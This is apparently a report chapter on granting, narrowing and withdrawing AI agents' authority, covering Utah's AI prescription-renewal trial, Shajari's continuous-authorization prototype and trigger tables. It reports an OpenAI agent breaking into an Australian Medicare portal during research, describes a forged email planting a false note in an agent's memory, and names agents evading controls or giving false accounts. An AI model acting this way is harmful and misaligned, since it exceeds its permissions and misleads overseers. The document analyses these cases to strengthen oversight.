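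Seven months after launch, the trial was still in phase one. Its twelve-month term ended in late October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. By then the state had started other medical pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that they have outside evaluators.

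### What doctors objected to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that financial motives had overridden patient safety. Doctronic's application had said the trial would give the board a chance to learn and shape policy, so the late notice is hard to defend. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

Alan Smith, who chairs the board, objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the Utah Academy of Family Physicians had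 "significant concerns" about a lack of guardrails. A federal check seems unlikely, since the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctronic's supporters can reply that ordinary renewals are often less thorough than these critics imply. The company says in its application that clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient, whereas its software asks every patient about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. In a memorandum on access to health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also compares the information available in the pilot with what doctors ordinarily have. This is a fair standard, but the trial doesn't measure performance against it. The state could randomly assign renewal requests to the software or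 to a clinic's usual process, and have doctors review both without knowing which was which.

### What 250 cases can show

Suppose the first phase had gone perfectly, with no errors in 250 cases. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be

3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%

At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 errors. A clean second phase of 1,000 patients would lower the bound to about 0.3%.

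The evidence is weaker for the most serious error, wrongly approving a renewal, which can hurt someone more directly than a needless referral to a doctor. The software approved only 72% of requests, so 250 cases would include about 180 approvals, which gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the rate of wrong approvals. The 250 patients are also spread over a list of 192 drugs that includes vitamin D and melatonin as well as blood thinners. If ten of them take a blood thinner and the software handles all ten correctly, the state still can't rule out a 26% error rate for those drugs.

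Legion's pass marks don't solve this problem because they apply to the total number of disagreements between the software and doctors, so all the permitted disagreements could fall on the riskiest drug. The software can pass the first test with four disagreements in 250 cases, which puts the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 3.6%, and the second with nine in 1,000, which puts it at about 1.6%. Many of these disagreements would do no harm.

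A clean run of 250 would be enough to rule out gross faults and start a phase in which doctors still review everything soon afterwards, but far too little to justify reviewing only a 5% sample. Prompt review matters because a doctor who checks a 90-day renewal the next morning can phone the patient before most of the pills are gone. Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two, so a doctor could do them at the end of the quarter, after most of the pills have been taken.

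### Objections to staging

The small number of blood thinner cases illustrates a general worry that success on easy cases gives a system permission to handle hard ones. The remedy is to promote a system separately for each kind of case, which takes more work. Politico's version of the Utah plan, with 250 cases in each class of drug, would have been better, but it would have required at least 2,250 reviews because the list has at least nine classes. Drugs in classes too rare to reach 250 cases can stay in phase one while the common ones move on.

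Rare harms are harder to catch because the early stages have too few cases to include them, and later sampling misses most of them. Suppose Doctronic reached 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000, or two a month, was dangerous. If doctors reviewed 5% of renewals, they would see a dangerous one about every ten months on average, after some twenty patients had received the wrong drug. Even at 10% it would take five months. The doctor would also have to recognise the problem, which may be impossible if the patient never mentioned the ulcer.

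The same staff would find more of these errors by reviewing every blood thinner renewal and very few vitamin renewals. The state could also check whether patients in the trial later went to hospital, since a file can look fine while the patient is bleeding. These checks will still miss some harms. Stages help with those mainly by limiting how many people a system can hurt before anyone notices the fault, so the number of patients in each phase is a safety limit as well as a sample size.

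A third complaint is that a single level of autonomy hides differences between actions. Feng and colleagues' five roles have this weakness because they describe the user's part in a task as a whole. Zeltser, who writes on computer security, addresses this with a table that gives an agent a separate level for each of five kinds of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An agent that cleans up old firewall rules might read rules on its own, switch off unused ones within limits, and need an engineer's approval to delete one. An action that falls under two kinds gets the lower of the two levels.

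The table also shows that a company can sometimes justify giving an agent more authority by changing the action instead of the agent. Zeltser describes an agent that removes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. If the agent quarantines the emails instead of permanently deleting them, an administrator can restore any that it removed by mistake, so the company can let the agent handle routine removals by itself.

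However, Zeltser's promotion criteria are weaker than they look. In one example, the firewall agent may delete rules within limits without individual approval after two quarters without an outage. The agent runs monthly, so if it proposes ten deletions each time, two clean quarters provide 60 trials and an upper bound of 5% on the outage rate. If it proposed two a month, there would be only 12 trials. A promotion criterion should therefore set a minimum number of cases as well as a period.

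Critics also say that ladders make the top look like the goal. Names such as "adaptive autonomous management" do sound like an achievement, and a team that stays at A2 for three years may feel that it has failed. Liu and Liu respond that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. Under Yi's proposal for aviation, regulators would sort decisions into those that a system may make alone, those that need human confirmation, and emergency decisions that it may make alone and people review afterwards. These categories don't form a single ladder, and a system could have more authority in an emergency than on an ordinary flight because there is no time to ask.

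Staying at the approval stage is not always cautious, though. Once a clerk approves payments out of habit, the agent is in effect acting alone, without the limits that acting alone requires. For frequent actions, a company that doesn't want to go further would often do better to keep the agent as an adviser or let it act alone under a low limit enforced by the bank. The company should decide at the outset which stage it wants to stop at, and why.

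Another objection is that stages are too slow. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from people not taking their medicine, and that friction in getting prescriptions causes about 30% of the problem. If the software does help, each month in phase one delays some of the benefit. But nobody knows how many of those deaths faster renewals would prevent, and the office hasn't yet measured the benefits. Patients still get their renewals during phase one, after a doctor checks each one, so the delay mostly takes up doctors' time.

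Commercial pressure is the most serious of these problems because it affects the evidence as well as the schedule. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed its early cases, and the company gains from every added drug and every request that no longer needs a doctor. It has not skipped phase one so far, but steps can also disappear unannounced. Michelle Mello, quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The agreement bars Doctronic from using its legal protection for services outside the approved plan, but is less clear about changes to the software itself. If the company tunes the software to approve more requests, the cases doctors reviewed before the change came from a more cautious system, so the count of 250 should start again.

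An organisation can protect its stages by setting the pass marks before the first case and publishing the results. It also helps if the person who decides whether the system advances loses nothing when it stays where it is. An ACAP partly does this by requiring signatures from a risk owner and the person who runs the agent, though both may work for the same company. Outside evaluators, like those in Utah's newer pilots, are more independent if they choose which cases to examine and the company can't move its system to the next stage without their results.

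## Narrowing and withdrawing authority

A test result justifies giving a system authority only while the conditions it was tested under still hold, and these can change even if the system doesn't. Suppose the company that let its agent pay small invoices after 3,000 clean trials buys a Polish firm, and a third of its invoices start arriving in Polish. The agent hasn't changed, but none of the trials covered invoices like these.

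A safeguard can also fail. If the bank moves to a new payment platform and the $20,000 daily limit doesn't carry over, the agent makes no more mistakes than before, but a single day's mistakes could now cost far more.

The company may also decide to tolerate less risk. If it cuts the losses it accepts from $400 to $100 a month, the highest acceptable error rate falls to one payment in 4,000, and the company needs 12,000 error-free trials to show that the agent meets that rate.

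### Updates, new tools and new memory

The company also needs new evidence when the system itself changes. Repeating every test after every change would be slow enough to discourage people from installing security fixes. The company can instead identify which results depended on the part that changed and repeat only those tests.

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
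| New model | The bank's refusal of payments above the limit | Error rate, explanations, recovery and joint performance |
| New tool, such as email | Error rate on invoices the agent handles without it | What the agent might leak or promise by email |
| New memory of past cases | The bank's limits again, but little about the agent's choices | The same cases with a full memory, and with a false note planted in it |

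Changes to an agent's memory are the easiest to miss, because an agent that keeps notes changes a little every day without a new version number. If a forged email in March leads it to note that a supplier's new bank account is "already verified", the fraudulent payment may not go out until June. Tests that start with an empty memory would not reveal the false note.

After a model update, the company can retest the agent on the 3,000 old invoices in hours because it already knows the right answers. The result will be too favourable if the agent retains information from those invoices, or if developers used them to fix earlier faults. The company can check for this by also running the agent on some current invoices without acting on its output.

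### From evidence to permitted authority

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes software that would reassess an agent's authority whenever something relevant changes. The owner first sets a ceiling, the most the agent may do. The software then works out how much of that authority the evidence currently supports:

1. It gathers evidence, such as test results and monitoring data.
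2. It keeps only the evidence that is valid and also applies to the present situation.
3. It determines which claims this evidence supports, such as "the agent can trade safely without supervision".
4. It uses the owner's policy to turn those claims into limits, which can never exceed the ceiling.

In symbols, if E is all the evidence available at time t and X is the current state of the system and its surroundings, the usable evidence is

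E* = {e in E : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)}

and the agent's authority is

A = F(ceiling, X, E*, C, P), with A ≤ ceiling

where C is the set of supported claims and P is the policy. The last condition means that A is no more permissive than the ceiling in any respect. Better evidence can restore authority below the ceiling, but only the owner can raise the ceiling itself.

Deciding whether to narrow an agent's authority depends mostly on distinguishing valid evidence from applicable evidence. A test report is invalid if it is forged or out of date, but even a genuine, recent report can fail to apply. Suppose testers found that a trading agent performed well in calm markets, and prices then start swinging violently. The report is still valid, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will perform now. Someone who checked only its date would leave the agent's authority unchanged.

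Shajari treats an agent that learns on the job in the same way. Its old evaluation remains valid but may not apply to its new skills or memory, even if they make it more capable. The owner can restrict it to simulations or approved actions until someone retests it, or let it keep only the permissions that the old evidence still supports. If the earlier tests explicitly covered this kind of learning, the agent may keep all its authority.

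### An old approval in a queue

Cutting an agent's limit doesn't automatically stop actions the system has already approved. In Shajari's main example, a trading system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and queues it. Before the order goes out, the system cuts the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, creating version 42. If the order was for $6,000 and the limit has fallen from $10,000 to $1,000, a program that checks only whether the order was approved will send an order that the agent is no longer allowed to place.

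Shajari's remedy is to attach the version number to each approval. A checkpoint in front of the broker compares that number with the current one, finds 41 instead of 42, and refuses the order. The agent can reapply, but the system must then judge the order from scratch under version 42. The number goes up whenever authority expands or narrows, so a higher version doesn't mean more authority.

Checking a single version number misses some outdated approvals. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance officer approves one order for $8,000 and then changes her mind. The agent's general authority hasn't changed, so its version number stays the same. Shajari proposes a second number for approvals that depend on conditions like this, but the prototype doesn't include it.

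The check can also refuse too much. The prototype keeps one version number for all of an agent's authority, so a cut in one kind of trading cancels waiting approvals for every other kind. That is safe for a handful of orders, but if 300 payments are waiting when a disruption hits, they could all come back for approval at once, when the supervisor is busiest. Separate version numbers for each kind of action would reduce the problem, and Shajari mentions them as a possible extension.

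The limit may also change just after the checkpoint has compared the version numbers, while the order is on its way. To close this gap completely, the broker or bank would have to check the version when it accepts the order. Changing the limit after that doesn't cancel the order.

### What the tests show

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading project and tested it in six situations.

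| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to trade options, which were outside its scope, and a product that nobody had listed | The software refused both |
| A less-tested model replaced the old one | The agent's authority shrank |
| The market left the tested conditions and later returned | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped, then authority returned |
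| Two owners with different policies faced the same market change | One policy gave a $1,000 limit and no live trading, the other $5,000 with live trading |
| Someone changed the dashboard's colour theme | Authority stayed the same |
| An order approved under version 1 arrived under version 2 | The software refused it and never called the broker |

The two owners had the same evidence and the same ceiling but reached different limits, because evidence alone doesn't determine how much risk to accept.

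All the tests used one domain and a simulated broker. To test outdated approvals, Shajari presented the old order directly to the checkpoint, without a queue. The tests therefore show only that the rules work as written in this prototype. Shajari doesn't claim that they would work across a real company, its bank and a slow network, and credits earlier work for many of the parts, including continuous permission checks and version numbers.

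A bigger limitation is that the software can't respond to a change until it learns about it. In the market test, Shajari changed a setting from a normal market to a novel one. Real markets aren't labeled this way, and nobody may have listed the condition that matters. Until someone or something notices the change, the old version number stays current and every check still passes.

### Triggers and responses

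A company doesn't need Shajari's software to use the idea. It can write the triggers into the grant, along with the response to each one, who may order it, and what would justify giving the authority back. For the invoice agent, the list could look like this:

| Trigger | Response | Who may order it | Evidence needed to restore authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions leave the tested range | Tighter limits or approval for the affected invoices | The clerk on duty, or software | Clean trials in the new conditions, or a lasting return to the old ones |
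| New model, tool or memory | Approval wherever the old evidence no longer applies | Software that detects the change | New results for the affected tests |
| A safeguard fails | Suspension of actions that relied on it | Anyone on duty | A test of the repair, and a review of what the agent did in the meantime |
| Too many errors | Advice only | The manager named in the grant | A known cause, a repair and a new count of clean trials |
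| The agent evades a control or gives a false account | Full suspension | Anyone on duty | An independent investigation and a new grant |
| The company tolerates less risk | Tighter limits | The manager named in the grant | Enough trials to meet the new limit |
| The supplier reports a serious incident elsewhere | Approval until the company knows whether it is exposed | The manager named in the grant | The cause, and a test for the same fault |

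More people should be able to reduce an agent's authority than to restore it. A needless stop usually wastes a few hours' work, but a late one can lead to large losses because an agent may build further actions on its first mistake, as an engineer warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The people who signed the grant of authority should decide whether to restore it, and the agent should have no say in whether the evidence for doing so is good enough.

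The company should define "too many errors" as a number, because even a satisfactory agent has bad months. If the agent averages two wrong payments a month, the rate the company originally accepted, it will by chance alone make three or more in about a third of months and five or more in about one month in nineteen. If the true rate triples, there is a 71% chance of at least five errors in the first month. These figures assume that errors occur independently and that the clerks find them all. A sensible rule would be to investigate after three errors in a month and restrict the agent to advice after five. A single payment to a forged account should be enough to suspend payments of that kind, whatever the monthly count.

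Restoring authority too quickly also causes problems. In Shajari's market test, the agent got its authority back as soon as conditions returned to normal. A real market could cross the threshold ten times in a day, and each crossing would cancel the waiting approvals. Shajari suggests a cool-down period. A company might require a week of normal conditions before restoring authority.

Suspending an agent also stops the supply of new evidence that could justify lifting the suspension. The agent can run silently to produce new results while people do the work, and then start again with small payments.

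### Withdrawing authority safely

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. It was reasonable to design it that way, because the autopilot no longer had reliable speed readings. But the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and with conflicting instruments. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators reported in 2012 that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at that height. MCAS kept its authority when its sensor failed, also with fatal results, so neither keeping nor withdrawing authority is safe by default.

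In an office, the problem is more often a lack of staff. Suppose the invoice agent handles 100 invoices a day, and the company has kept only one clerk who can process them by hand, at 40 a day. If a manager suspends the agent, 60 invoices a day go unpaid, or 600 after two working weeks, and by then some suppliers may have stopped delivering.

The company could give the clerk the 40 riskiest invoices and leave the other 60 with the agent. If the agent's error rate has tripled to 0.3%, the company would lose at most about $36 a day on average on those 60 payments of up to $200 each, which is probably less than it would cost to leave them unpaid. But if a thief has found a way to steer the agent, the loss could approach the bank's daily limit of $20,000, and the manager should suspend the agent at once and accept the backlog.

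An AI system's authority is easiest to withdraw when people have an alternative. About three weeks after the Cruise crash in San Francisco, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits with immediate effect, and passengers could take another taxi. Suspending Doctronic's trial in Utah would also be fairly easy while few patients depend on it. It would be much harder if clinics had cut the staff who handle prescription renewals, because patients could then run out of medicine.

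A company should plan how to withdraw an AI system's authority before granting it. It has to decide how much of the work people must be able to do without the system, keep enough staff for that, and have them practise. If an update causes trouble, going back to the previous model may be better than suspending the system, provided the supplier still offers that model and the evidence about it still applies. When authority is withdrawn, someone should first stop new actions, then recheck pending approvals. The staff who take over need a list of which tasks the system has finished, which it hasn't started, and which are in doubt.

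### Reporting incidents: the Medicare breach

People can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to show how slowly news of the breach spread.

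| Interval | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Live monitoring of what agents do on other people's systems |
| From that record to an email to the government on 10 September | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the first time staff looked at it | About 36 hours | A call to a named person |
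| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Rules for passing such reports upwards |

OpenAI had found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It sent the email to an address where the public can report security flaws, and described the incident as a "security vulnerability". Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the email during a daily check of that inbox. The agency had gone almost three months without a warning from OpenAI that its portal had a security flaw.

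Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that officials were furious about the delay. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also investigated the government's side. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate" and found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents of this kind.

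The review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further on 10 November, saying that AI companies would have to report breaches and that the government would consider changes to criminal law, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Australia to Mandate AI Breach Reporting, Create Regulator After OpenAI Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government intends to legislate in 2027.

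A deadline would help, but one that ran from the day a company discovered an incident would have affected only the 29 days or so between OpenAI's record and its email. The longest delay may well have come before that, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. Such a rule could even reward companies that don't look very hard for incidents. Australia could avoid this by also requiring developers to monitor their agents, and by counting from the day a competent developer would have noticed the incident.

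Without waiting for the law to require it, businesses that use agents can write into the supplier's contract a deadline for reporting incidents, including those at other customers. They can also name someone who will answer the phone.
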